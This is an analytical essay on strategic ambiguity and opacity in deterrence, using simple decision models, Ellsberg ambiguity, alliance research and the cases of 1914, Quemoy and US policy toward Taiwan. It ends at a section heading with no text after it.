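# Strategic ambiguity and deliberate opacity in deterrence

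## Deterrence and the kinds of uncertainty that might serve it

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. A state can convince a rival that an attack would fail, or threaten to punish the attacker so heavily that even a successful attack would leave it worse off. Extended deterrence means deterring attacks on an ally or partner by promising to fight for it. This is usually harder than deterring attacks on oneself, because the defender would be risking its own soldiers' lives over another state's territory.

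In either case the rival has to believe the threat. Credibility is the degree to which others expect a state to do what it has threatened or promised. According to Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, it depends on others believing that the state has both the means and the will to act. This will is usually called resolve, a readiness to accept the losses that fighting brings. The think tank adds that the rival must also expect to come to no harm if it holds back, since a country that expects punishment in any case has little reason to do so.

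The obvious way to make a threat believable is strategic clarity, which means announcing in advance that one will respond, and to what. Some governments have instead kept rivals uncertain for decades. Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving unclear whether, when or how one would respond, as the United States has long done by not committing itself on whether it would fight for Taiwan. Opacity is the refusal to acknowledge or show a capability. Israel, for example, will not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, though almost everyone believes it does. Both policies rest on the assumption that a rival's doubt can provide at least some of the deterrence that a firm threat would.

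### When a chance of a response is enough

Suppose an attacker gains G if nobody responds and loses L if somebody does, and count staying at home as zero. If the attacker puts the chance of a response at q, an attack is worth on average

(1 − q) × G − q × L

This is negative, and the attacker holds back, when q is greater than G/(G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. At a 10% chance of a response, the attack is worth 5 on average and looks attractive; at 30%, it is worth −5. Raising the attacker's estimate from 30% to 100% would make the attack look even worse, but 30% was already enough to deter the attacker. This is the basic reason to think that certainty may be unnecessary. Larger losses lower the threshold, so if the response might be nuclear and L is 990, it falls to 1%.

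Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, famously said, roughly, that a 5% credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviets, but it took 95% to reassure the allies. By the formula, 5% is the right threshold for an attacker whose possible loss is nineteen times its possible gain. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) quotes the remark to dispute that it still holds. The point about allies is still easy to understand, because an ally with a 5% chance of rescue has a 95% chance of fighting alone.

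In the formula, G, L and the zero for doing nothing are all the attacker's own valuations, so a defender who aims for just enough doubt has to guess them. If the attacker expects to lose 10 by doing nothing, perhaps because it is losing its chance to gain a territory it wants, the threshold in the example doubles to 40%. Seibt (2026), writing about Taiwan, calls deterrence of this sort precarious because it relies on the calculations and assumptions of Chinese leaders.

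Doubt can also differ in its source. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a lecture the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave in 1959, treats a threat as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the result or punishes. Punishing usually hurts the punisher too, so the threat starts out implausible. A threatener can make it more credible by binding itself irrevocably or by putting up something it would forfeit. It can also leave the victim unsure what the rational response would be, or seem irrational. Strategic ambiguity mostly relies on the victim's uncertainty about what would be rational.

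A state may benefit if rivals are unsure whether it would retaliate, but it is hurt if they are unsure whether it would attack unprovoked. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, imagined a Soviet government choosing between an all-out nuclear strike and waiting. Waiting carries the risk that the Americans strike first, and the more likely that seems, the more attractive a Soviet first strike becomes. Ellsberg called the probability of an American strike at which the two options are equally good the "critical risk". Suppose the Soviets value no war at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −80. The critical risk is then 60/80, or 75%. If the United States then puts missiles in Europe that are dangerous if fired first but easy to destroy on the ground, the Soviet value of striking first is still about −60, but that of being struck first falls to, say, −120.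 The critical risk drops to 50%, so a weaker suspicion of an American attack is enough to start the war.

### What a state can leave unclear

"Ambiguity" covers at least four different objects, and they enter the attacker's calculation in different places.

A state can leave unclear whether it would fight at all, as the United States does over Taiwan. This directly affects q, the probability of a response. A state can also leave unclear what weapons it has, as Israel does with its nuclear arsenal. The attacker may then be confident of a response but still not know how large the loss L would be.

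A state can also leave unclear which act would trigger a response. An attacker may then know that an invasion is more likely to draw a response than a border raid, but not at what point between them the likelihood jumps. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, cites the senior lawyer of the American nuclear command on the traditional US formula for responding to attacks with weapons of mass destruction, which is that Washington would "consider all options available to us". The formula rules out no response and does not commit the United States to a particular one. States with rival AI programmes could face the same uncertainty if they threatened to sabotage each other's projects without saying how much progress would trigger the sabotage.

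The fourth object of uncertainty is the location of a state's forces. Here doubt strengthens deterrence, reversing the usual relation, because an attacker cannot destroy a submarine it cannot find, and retaliation is therefore more certain. Ellsberg preferred submarines and mobile missiles to fixed missiles for this reason. A state can still show resolve while hiding its forces' positions. In March 2022, according to Perkovich, President Macron sent two more French nuclear-armed submarines to join the one always at sea. France did not announce the move, but Macron meant Russia to detect it.

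Ambiguity differs from secrecy because it deters only if rivals know there is something to be uncertain about. A weapon that nobody suspects deters nobody. Perkovich similarly distinguishes gestures, which a government wants its rivals to notice, from real preparations for nuclear use, which it would probably try to hide to avoid a preemptive strike.

Bluffing differs from ambiguity in that the bluffer makes a definite threat without intending to carry it out. An ambiguous speaker can truthfully say afterwards that they made no definite threat, as Vladimir Putin did in October 2022 when he said "All we did was hint". The US broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich accepts one of them as serious, in September and October 2022, when American intelligence put the chance of nuclear use at up to 50% if Russian lines collapsed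 and Russia's hold on Crimea was in doubt. He classes most of the rest as allusions to Russia's arsenal or as symbolic gestures, and these were too imprecise to count as bluffs.

Plain inconsistency is the hardest kind of uncertainty to distinguish from deliberate ambiguity. Perkovich points out that leaders may disagree among themselves or may not know what they would do. When Donald Trump wrote in 2018 that his nuclear button was bigger than Kim Jong Un's and that it worked, he might have been hinting at a secret ability to make North Korean missiles fail, or he might have meant nothing. *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, goes further and counts contradictory messages among the tools that states use on purpose. The target cannot see whether the speaker intended the inconsistency, so accidental inconsistency may deter as well as deliberate ambiguity,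 at least for a while. ICDS also calls ambiguity "a wasting asset" because its effect wears off. By 2024 Western governments were sending Ukraine weapons they had once thought too risky to send, and when the retaliation Russia had hinted at did not follow, they lowered their estimate of q.

### Known risks and Ellsberg ambiguity

The formula assumes that the attacker has a value for q, but often it will not. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces a known risk, because he knows the odds even though he does not know where the ball will land. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) is about situations where people have no odds to work with.

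Ellsberg's best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing black for the same prize. Yet many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense if they think there are fewer than thirty black balls, and the second if they think there are more than thirty. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but they follow a pattern, since each time people picked the bet whose odds they knew. Economists call uncertainty about unknown odds ambiguity. It is called Ellsberg ambiguity here to distinguish it from the policy of strategic ambiguity, which may or may not produce it.

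If advisers to the attacker with a 20% threshold can say only that the chance of a response is somewhere between 5% and 40%, the formula no longer gives an answer. A leader who plans for the worst case will assume 40% and not attack, while a more optimistic one will assume 5% and attack. If leaders dislike unknown odds as much as people facing the urn do, vagueness might deter better than a known risk at the midpoint of that range. Ben-Haim, in *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, makes a similar point about planners, who may reject the option that looks better because it is also far more uncertain. But this helps the defender only when attacking is the more uncertain course. A government that finds the future under peace even harder to predict could choose war for the same reason.

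### Why peace through uncertainty is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that wars are costly. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can go to war at a cost of $20 with an even chance of winning all of it. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If rational states fight anyway, something has stopped them from agreeing on such a split. Fearon gives two main explanations. One is that states cannot always trust each other to keep a bargain. The other is that a state has private information, which it knows about itself and the other side does not, and an incentive to misrepresent it. A weak state gains by posing as a strong one, and a strong state may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise.

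Asking the other side does not help, because both sides know about the incentive to mislead. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed little in Berlin. Ten years earlier Russia had refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria, convinced that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's leaders knew much more than Russia did about their own army and about Russian weaknesses in the region, and their chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance of winning if they attacked at once.

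On this account, a state that deliberately keeps its rival uncertain adds to one of the main causes of war. Anyone who thinks uncertainty keeps the peace has to explain how something that causes war can also prevent it.

Fearon's own model provides part of an explanation. In it, one state takes as much as it likes, and the other then accepts the loss or fights. If the taker knows that war is worth $30 to its victim, it takes $70 and the victim accepts, so full information can bring peace on poor terms for the victim. Now suppose the taker thinks the victim might be tougher, with war costing it only $5 and so worth $45. The taker can grab $55 safely, or it can grab $70 and end up with a war, worth $30 to itself, if the victim is tough. The bolder grab gains $15 if it succeeds and loses $25 if it fails, so the taker should settle for $55 if it puts the chance of toughness above 15/40, or 37.5%,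 which is again G/(G + L). Above that threshold, the taker's doubt saves a weak victim $15 without a war, but below it the taker grabs $70 and risks war.

The effect of doubt also seems to depend on what the doubt is about. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) asked which of Fearon's conclusions hold under every possible way of bargaining. When states agree on who would probably win and are unsure only about each other's costs, at least one bargaining procedure always avoids war, but none does when they are unsure about the value of war in general. This is some reason to think that doubt about resolve is less dangerous than doubt about strength, although governments in a crisis may never find a procedure that avoids war.

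Fearon's argument counts against vague threats in another way. He holds that talk is informative only when it carries a penalty that would put off a less resolved state. *The “Commitment Trap” Revisited* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports a survey experiment on nuclear threats with 1,000 Americans. Respondents disapproved of a leader who backed down from an explicit threat, but not of one who backed down from an ambiguous threat. This helps a president who wants room to retreat, but it also means that an irresolute president could make the ambiguous threat with just as little risk of disapproval for backing down. A rival who knows that should give the threat less weight.

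### Arming, provocation and attack

In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) call deterrence a success only when nobody disturbs the status quo. This is stricter than the usual test, since people often say that deterrence worked if no war broke out. They note that another scholar had coded the Berlin crisis of 1948 as a success. War did not follow, but a challenge had plainly occurred.

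A policy can improve one of three outcomes (attack, provocation or arming) while worsening another. Attack means war itself. Provocation is a challenge short of war, whether from the rival or from a protected party that feels safe enough to take risks. Arming is building or acquiring weapons. Perkovich describes the best-known case of such a trade-off, the stability-instability paradox: because nuclear weapons deter large wars, a state may feel freer to commit smaller aggressions, trusting that its opponent will not escalate. Deterring attack can also require more arming. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* presents a formal model in which conventional forces affect how long a war lasts, and so how likely it is to turn nuclear by accident. It finds that this danger may mean deterrence requires larger armies rather than smaller ones.

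## How one unclear promise can restrain two rivals

Fearon's argument concerns two states, but many crises involve three: a patron, the smaller protégé it protects, and a challenger. If the patron stays neutral, the challenger can attack at little risk. If the patron firmly promises to fight, the challenger will probably hold back, but the protégé may start quarrels it would otherwise avoid, or neglect its own army, because the patron will bear much of the burden. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with insurance take more risks. A patron that wants peace has to restrain both of the others, a task the political scientist Robert Jervis called dual deterrence.

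The United States had this problem in 1954, when Mao Zedong's forces shelled Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held from their base on Taiwan. As Brett Benson recounts in *Constructing International Security* (2012), the Eisenhower administration wanted to stop a Communist advance but feared that Chiang would use a guarantee of the offshore islands to drag the United States into a war on the mainland. The treaty it signed with Chiang that year named Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, and covered other places only if both governments agreed to add them. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, called the strategy "deterrence by uncertainty".

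### Two limits on one belief

Suppose the challenger and the protégé both believe the patron would intervene with probability p. The challenger faces the same choice as in the earlier formula, with p in place of q. It gains G if the patron stays out and loses L if the patron intervenes, so it holds back when p is greater than G/(G + L).

The protégé's gamble runs the other way. Suppose it is considering a provocation, such as a raid across the border. It gains B if the patron defends it and loses D if it has to face the consequences alone. Counting restraint as zero, the provocation is worth on average

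p × B − (1 − p) × D

This is negative when p is less than D/(B + D). An unclear promise can therefore restrain both rivals if it leaves p above the challenger's limit and below the protégé's.

With G = 30 and L = 70, the floor is 30/100, or 0.3. With B = 20 and D = 80, the ceiling is 80/100, or 0.8. If both sides see a 50% chance of intervention, an attack is worth −20 to the challenger and a provocation is worth −30 to the protégé, so neither acts. A firm promise would raise p to 1 and make the provocation worth 20, while a declaration of neutrality would make the attack worth 30. Any belief between 0.3 and 0.8 restrains both sides, so the patron doesn't need to be very precise.

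Suppose the challenger wants the territory badly and fears the war less, with G = 90 and L = 60, while the protégé has more to gain from a provocation and less to lose, with B = 60 and D = 40. The floor rises to 90/150, or 0.6, and the ceiling drops to 40/100, or 0.4, so no value of p deters both. A patron that sets p at 0.5 deters neither, because the attack is then worth 15 to the challenger and the provocation 10 to the protégé. It would do better to choose which of the two it most wants to stop.

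Rearranging the two limits shows that there is room between them only if G × B is smaller than L × D. The products are 600 and 5,600 in the first example and 5,400 and 2,400 in the second, so only the first leaves room. This kind of ambiguity therefore suits disputes in which both sides have much to lose and little to gain. Arming the protégé has a mixed effect because it lowers the floor by making an attack less rewarding, but also lowers the ceiling by reducing what the protégé would lose by fighting alone.

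The same ceiling on p applies when a protégé is tempted to neglect its defences. B is then the money it saves, and D is the extra harm it suffers if it has to fight unprepared and alone. If the patron keeps p below the ceiling, the protégé arms more, which the patron may welcome but the challenger will not.

A patron could also promise to fight only if the challenger starts the war. In principle this removes the conflict between the two limits, since p is then close to 1 after an unprovoked attack and close to 0 after a provocation. But the patron has to be able to tell which of the two has happened, and Benson argues that Washington would have struggled to work out who had started any given fight around Quemoy. The islands were small and scattered along the Chinese coast, and both sides used the area for skirmishes.

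Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) show in a formal model that an alliance can make a protégé more aggressive and that, under some conditions, the added aggressiveness strengthens deterrence. One explanation is that a challenger may expect a frightened protégé to give in without a fight, but cannot count on such an easy victory over one that is sure of help and will resist. A patron that focuses only on restraining its protégé could lose this advantage.

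### When each side fears the worst

The second example has no solution only because both sides assign the same probability, p, to intervention. If the challenger thought intervention likely and the protégé thought it unlikely, both would hold back. The political scientist Glenn Snyder recommended aiming for this pair of pessimistic beliefs.

Eisenhower tried to restrain both sides over Quemoy by telling them different things. In secret notes attached to their treaty with the United States, the Nationalists had to accept that Washington would decide for itself whether to help them. Meanwhile, Eisenhower and Dulles talked freely in public about using nuclear weapons against Communist China. Benson doubts that a patron can rely on this approach, because the challenger and the protégé both know that the patron has a reason to frighten each of them. Once they allow for that, the two messages may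 cancel out.

In *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, Stanca and Porcellacchia (2023) model a great power, such as the United States, deciding whether to protect an actor such as Taiwan against another great power, such as China. Neutrality invites aggression, and protection leads Taiwan to invest less in its own defence. They find that the strategy that deters most is ambiguous in Ellsberg's sense, meaning that nobody can put a probability on intervention. China then holds back as if the United States would certainly fight, while Taiwan prepares as if the United States certainly would not.

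In the second example, suppose outsiders can tell from the patron's policy only that the chance of intervention is between 0.2 and 0.8, and suppose each side plans for its own worst case. The challenger's worst case is that the patron fights, so it acts as if the chance were 0.8, which is above its floor of 0.6. The protégé's worst case is that the patron stays out, so it acts as if the chance were 0.2, which is below its ceiling of 0.4. The patron has told both sides the same thing without lying to either. Both hold back, although no single probability believed by both could have restrained them both.

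Game theorists have studied this kind of reasoning. *The Strategic Use of Ambiguity* describes what it calls Ellsberg games, in which players can choose a move by drawing from an urn of unknown composition, as well as by tossing a fair coin or rolling a die. The other players judge each of their options by the worst odds they cannot rule out. Every ordinary equilibrium of the game remains, but quite different ones can also appear. The paper's main example is a negotiation among three players.

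Stanca and Porcellacchia's strategy stops working when the challenger becomes about as strong as the patron, because the challenger can then offer security guarantees too. A protégé that expects its patron to abandon it has little reason to refuse. The patron has to make a firm commitment to keep the protégé from switching sides, and it gives up some deterrence by doing so. Stanca and Porcellacchia use this to explain why great powers gain more allies as they approach parity, as with NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and why, as they saw it in 2023, the United States was about to give up ambiguity towards Taiwan.

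The argument fits Cold War Europe better than Taiwan. A European state caught between the two blocs could choose its protector, but the rival guarantor for Taiwan would be China, the state it wants protection from. Benson, writing a decade earlier, assumed that the United States was Taiwan's only possible defender. If that is still true, China's growing strength may weaken deterrence by reducing L, but it gives Taiwan no obvious alternative to an unclear American promise.

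The bigger worry is the assumption that each side considers only its worst case. Ellsberg's urn shows that many people avoid unknown odds, but not that governments plan this pessimistically. Suppose instead that each side gives some weight to its worst case and the rest to its best. With a range of 0.2 to 0.8, the challenger and the protégé in the second example each hold back only if they give the worst case more than two thirds of the weight.

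Optimism reverses the result. A hopeful challenger acts on 0.2 and attacks, and a hopeful protégé acts on 0.8 and provokes. Leaders seriously considering war are probably less cautious than most, and some will have advisers who tell them what they want to hear. Pessimism is more plausible in protégés. Healey's remark about reassuring the allies assumes that they worry about abandonment, which is sensible for a small state next to a large one. The model's prediction that ambiguity restrains the protégé therefore looks sounder than its prediction that ambiguity restrains the challenger, and an attack is usually more dangerous than a provocation.

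### Whether a patron can stay undecided

Even if both sides would respond to doubt as the theory requires, the patron has to keep them in doubt. A rival that understands the patron's interests may be able to work out whether it would fight if war came. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped shape Cold War thinking about threats, objected to the treatment of Quemoy on these grounds, arguing that a threat is weaker if the other side can see the loophole. In Fearon's later work on signalling, a challenger similarly takes anything less than full commitment as a sign that the defender will stay out.

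Benson answers that both arguments leave out the protégé. If a patron has nobody to restrain, it has no good reason to be vague, and vagueness suggests weakness. But a patron with a reckless protégé would want to be vague even if it fully intended to fight, and the challenger knows this. This seems right, and it makes vagueness less of a sign of weakness, but it doesn't by itself show that p is above the floor.

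Doubt can also persist because the patron is truly indifferent between fighting and staying out. In a later model by Zagare and Kilgour, the patron is indifferent because it does not know whether the protégé would punish desertion by joining another power. Benson finds this too narrow, since nobody in Washington in 1954 worried that Chiang would change sides.

Scholars disagree about how the protégé's alternatives affect the patron's ambiguity. In Zagare and Kilgour's model, the protégé's threat to realign helps sustain the patron's ambiguous position, and the patron's deterrent is most effective when the protégé can make that threat. In Stanca and Porcellacchia's model, a rival offer ends the ambiguity. The political scientist Timothy Crawford had earlier argued that a patron can restrain both sides only when the protégé has no other patron to turn to, which is closer to the second view.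 The models differ in too many ways for one to refute the other, but a government that relies on ambiguity should know which one better fits its protégé.

Benson prefers a third route, in which the patron publicly commits to a chance of intervening and leaves the decision to something outside its control. He suggests that a patron that wanted a 25% chance could promise to fight if two randomly chosen world leaders turned out to be taller than a third, though the odds of that are actually one in three. The practical version is a treaty that leaves the decision to another body, whose answer nobody knows when the treaty is signed. A legislature's decision would not be fully random, because its members follow events and care about the outcome, so a rival can study them much as it would study a president.

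A patron that designs ambiguity in advance needs to bind itself to the plan, because the plan can fail once the patron knows what situation it is in. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a similar problem, in which a defender is either a "high" or a "low" type and can send a costly signal before the challenger moves. In one version of the paper's best scheme, the high type sends the signal and the low type stays silent. If nothing holds the defender to this plan, the low type also gains by sending the signal, and the scheme fails.

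The patron may not need to create uncertainty deliberately. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that whether the United States would fight for Taiwan depends on the circumstances, and that nobody deciding in a crisis would consult earlier speeches. If so, the uncertainty is genuine, but the patron no longer chooses p. Its indecision may or may not put p between the floor and the ceiling, and speeches will do little to change p.

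The value of p may also change. The Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* argues that the meaning of a limited commitment can change once a crisis starts. A patron that was free to walk away in peacetime may now have its reputation at stake. A protégé that expects this could use a crisis to raise p, which is the behaviour that ambiguity was meant to discourage.

### What states write into their treaties

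Despite these difficulties, governments do sign ambiguous treaties. Benson counted 259 alliances between 1816 and 2000 that were meant to deter threats to a member. Of these, 74 promised help whatever happened, 139 promised it only if an outsider started the conflict, and 46 left the signatories free to decide whether to help. The 1948 Soviet alliance with Romania is in the first group because it did not tie Soviet help against Germany to any particular act. Eisenhower's treaty with Chiang is in the last group.

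Roughly one in six deterrent alliances was ambiguous, and conditional promises were three times as common. Most states that worried about moral hazard seem to have dealt with it by making their help depend on which side attacked first. The count covers only formal treaties, so it leaves out commitments based on policy statements, including the current American commitment to Taiwan.

Benson's theory is about which of the three a patron will choose. Moral hazard matters less when the patron cares a great deal about the protégé's safety and wants disputes settled the same way as the protégé does. It matters more when the patron is strong, because a protégé has more to gain from powerful help. A strong patron can't easily solve this by promising only a little help, since once it joins a war it will want to win.

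In the theory, ambiguity also has an advantage over conditional promises, because it can restrain a protégé that would use a guarantee to demand more in negotiations without starting a war. In the earlier dispute over $100, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it $20, so each will settle for anything above $30. If a patron is certain to help and its help raises the protégé's chance of winning to 80%, war is worth $60 to the protégé, which will refuse any smaller share. If the patron has only a 50% chance of helping, war is worth $45. In the chapter *A Theory of Commitment Design*, Benson argues that uncertainty about intervention gives both disputants a reason to moderate their demands, which may bring a settlement closer to what the patron wants.

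In *Testing the Implications for Alliance Design*, Benson drew four predictions from his models and tested them on the alliance data. Ambiguous treaties should be more common when the allies want different things, and when a powerful patron protects a weak protégé. Stronger protégés should tend to get conditional promises. Where the patron cannot observe hostile acts, conditional promises should give way to ambiguous or unconditional ones, since a condition that nobody can check is of little use. All four predictions concern which treaties governments choose, so even if they hold, governments might be choosing ambiguity for the reasons Benson gives and still be wrong to expect peace from it.

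Benson's evidence on conflict mainly suggests that unconditional promises are dangerous. *Unpacking Alliances* (Benson 2011) separates deterrent alliances from "compellent" ones, which aim to force concessions from an outsider. When a potential attacker belonged to an unconditional compellent alliance, conflict was 249% more likely, or about three and a half times as likely, and the link was especially strong for violent conflict. Conditional compellent alliances had no discernible relationship with conflict. Moral hazard would lead us to expect this contrast. But states join compellent alliances because they already want something from another state, so the 249% can't be taken as the increase in risk from a firm promise to a peaceful protégé.

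Campbell (2019) points out that most research treats alliances as if they were independent of the danger of war, although states often sign them because they expect trouble. Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) note in *Ally provocateur* that states seeking peace may also knowingly ally with leaders who want to overturn the status quo. Researchers disagree on whether defensive alliances provoke or deter. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* re-examined the data of both camps and found signs that such alliances provoke only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do. If that is right, a firm promise is safest in an old rivalry, where the challenger is already dangerous and the promise is less likely to alarm a neighbour that meant no harm.

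### July 1914

Critics of this argument usually cite the conduct of Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, in the weeks before the First World War. Grey would not promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral, and would not promise France and Russia anything beyond the loose understandings Britain had reached with them in 1904 and 1907. Many historians and political scientists believe that this at least failed to stop an avoidable escalation. Some also argue that it misled both Germany and Austria and their rivals, France and Russia, about what Britain would do. Critics of vague commitments make similar arguments about Czechoslovakia and Poland in 1938 and 1939, and about the mixed signals from Washington before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

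If Grey misled both camps into hoping for the best, 1914 was the reverse of the Ellsberg model. Because Britain had not said what it would do, Berlin could hope that it would stay out, while Paris and St Petersburg could hope that it would come in. Neither side therefore had enough reason to back down.

Benson replies that Grey's vagueness may not have been a strategy. Grey wanted to respond to the emergency in the Balkans but feared a backlash from a British public set on neutrality, and a minister under that sort of pressure will naturally send weak signals. On this view, 1914 is weak evidence about commitments that a patron has deliberately made uncertain. Benson applies the same distinction even to a case that would otherwise seem to support the theory. In the late 1940s the Truman administration gave Chiang's Nationalists half-hearted support, which could look like a deliberate attempt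 to restrain both sides in the Chinese civil war. Benson, following the political scientist Thomas Christensen, argues instead that the administration wanted to abandon Chiang but had to appease his supporters at home.

The reply defends the theory better than the policy. Germany had to act on what it could see, and an undecided minister would have looked much the same to it as one who was being ambiguous on purpose. Elected governments are often divided, so a patron that chooses ambiguity can expect rivals to wonder whether it is simply divided too.

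Grey's critics have to show that clarity would have worked. A public promise to fight beside France and Russia might well have stopped Germany, but Paris and St Petersburg would have heard it too, and it could have made them less willing to compromise. If deterring Germany required a higher probability of British intervention than Russia could have expected and still been careful, Grey was in the position of the second example, and no single statement about British intentions could have restrained both Germany and Russia.

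## The American promise to Taiwan

Eisenhower's treaty with Chiang lasted a quarter of a century. President Carter ended it because Washington wanted Beijing's help against the Soviet Union and Beijing insisted on a break with Taipei. The United States recognised the People's Republic on 1 January 1979, and the treaty expired a year later. Since then no American government has either signed a promise to defend Taiwan or ruled out defending it. *The Ambiguity of Strategic Clarity* (Johnston, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) notes that Richard Bush, long a leading figure in Washington's Taiwan policy, described the aim as dual deterrence.

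### What Washington has put in writing

Many members of Congress thought Carter had left Taiwan exposed, and Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which he signed in April 1979. In it, Congress declared that any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, would be "of grave concern to the United States". Congress also made it American policy "to maintain the capacity of the United States to resist any resort to force" against the people of Taiwan. If a threat arises, the president and Congress must together determine "appropriate action".

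These provisions do not promise that the United States will fight. A country can maintain the capacity to resist and choose not to use it, and "appropriate action" could mean anything from fighting a naval war to issuing a statement. Congress made a firmer commitment on weapons, declaring in the Act that the United States "will make available" the arms Taiwan needs to defend itself. The law therefore leaves open whether the United States would intervene, but commits it to making an invasion harder.

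The Act also has no exception for an attack that Taiwan provokes. Presidents and their officials warn Taipei instead, and have long said that the United States does not support independence and opposes unilateral changes to the status quo by either side. Diplomats follow that wording closely because a president can change it in a single sentence.

In August 1982 the Reagan administration told Beijing that it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. To calm Taipei, it also gave what became known as the Six Assurances. The administration said it had not set a date for ending the sales, agreed to consult Beijing about them, or agreed to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. It also said it would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing, press Taiwan to negotiate, or change its position on sovereignty over the island. These assurances also do not commit the United States to fight for Taiwan.

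The policy had its hardest test in 1995 and 1996. Washington let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell University. China then fired missiles into the seas near Taiwan in the summer of 1995 and again in March 1996, just before the island's first direct presidential election. Between the two rounds, Chinese officials asked Joseph Nye, then at the Pentagon, what the United States would do in a war over Taiwan. Nye answered that neither side knew, because it would depend on the circumstances. In March President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups toward Taiwan.

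No war followed, but deterrence had failed by Zagare and Kilgour's stricter test, since China had challenged the status quo. Johnston and colleagues attribute both the 1996 exercises and a near-crisis in 2007, over a Taiwanese referendum on joining the United Nations, partly to Chinese fears that Taiwan was heading for independence. Ambiguity had not stopped Taiwanese leaders from acting in ways Beijing considered provocative.

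### Whether doubt restrains Taipei

If moral hazard is a serious problem in Taiwan, people there should become more supportive of independence, or less willing to pay for their own defence, as they grow more confident of American help. *Strategic Ambiguity or Strategic Clarity* (Wang, 2025) examines this argument using surveys from the past twenty years. Wang concludes that ambiguity remains crucial to peace in the strait, but thinks that the policy needs adjusting because China has become more determined to change the status quo, and that this need not mean a straight choice between ambiguity and clarity.

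Polls can measure whether people think American help depends on what Taiwan does. Duke University's *2025 Taiwan National Security Studies Survey* asked what the United States would do if China attacked because Taiwan had declared independence. Respondents could answer that it would send troops, provide only weapons, provide only non-military help or do nothing. The survey then asked the same question about an attack while Taiwan kept to the status quo. Anyone who expects troops in both cases thinks American help is unconditional, so Washington's warning has not reached them.

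The survey also asks people whether they would support independence if it led to a Chinese attack, and whether they would if it did not. The gap between those answers shows how much fear of an attack reduces support for independence, and that fear would exist whatever Washington said. In the model of the two limits, a provocation is worthwhile if the patron comes to help. This is doubtful for Taiwan, because the war would be fought on and around the island. If even a successful defence would leave the Taiwanese worse off than they are now, a firm American promise would tempt them to seek independence only if they expected the promise to prevent a Chinese attack.

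Johnston and colleagues tested the effect of American promises more directly, with two survey experiments on random samples of Taiwanese. In November 2019 they asked people to imagine that China had attacked. Some read that the United States had stayed neutral, others that it was hesitating, and others that it had come to Taiwan's defence. Three of the six versions also said that Taiwan had declared independence beforehand. Respondents rated their willingness to fight on a ten-point scale. Willingness was lowest when the United States stayed neutral, higher when it hesitated, and highest when it intervened. It was also lower when Taiwan had declared independence first.

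The second experiment, a year later, measured support for independence. When American help was uncertain, 15% said they were very likely to support independence and 24% somewhat likely. When help was certain, the figures were 20% and 27%, so total support rose from about 39% to about 47%.

An eight-point rise gives some support to the worry about moral hazard. But the figures measure support for independence if China uses force, when a declaration could no longer start the war. People might answer differently about a peacetime declaration that risked starting one. The first experiment also suggests a drawback to ambiguity. American hesitation left the Taiwanese less willing to fight than a firm commitment did, and hesitation is roughly what they would see in a crisis if Washington had kept its options open. An attacker has more reason to attack if it expects weaker resistance.

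There is also little sign that most Taiwanese want to risk declaring independence, which ambiguity is supposed to discourage. According to China-US Focus, 67% of respondents in one round of the national security survey agreed that Taiwan has no need to declare independence because it is already independent under the name Republic of China. Sun writes in *Conditional Preference in the Taiwan Strait* that Lai Ching-te, now the president, told the legislature the same in 2017. IGCC's *Does Taiwan Have the Will to Defend Itself* reports "little appetite for risk" in its survey.

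Ambiguity may still contribute to this caution. Wen-Chin Wu, a political economist at Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, found that many people interpret ambiguity as a source of risk. APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* explains that unclear commitments can lead them to think Taiwan must limit its own actions because it might have to face an escalation alone. The policy is meant to encourage this restraint, but the people who feel it are not reassured.

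Taiwan's defence spending fits the theory less well. Stanca and Porcellacchia predict that ambiguity makes Taiwan prepare for the worst, but for decades it spent about 2% of its GDP on defence, according to *How to Avoid War Over Taiwan* (McFaul, 2026). More than half of Wu's respondents expected the United States to use force in Taiwan's defence, so many Taiwanese evidently do not plan for the worst case. They may also have doubted that an attack was coming. In an October 2024 poll reported in *Most Taiwanese would defend island against China, poll finds* (DW, 2024), most people considered an attack within five years highly unlikely.

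Support for higher defence spending has since grown, at least in principle. In the IGCC survey, 53.5% of respondents wanted defence spending to rise to 3% of GDP and 69.5% wanted Taiwan to buy American arms. Wu found that support for more spending falls sharply when the question mentions higher taxes, especially if the pressure to spend comes from the United States.

### What outsiders know about Beijing

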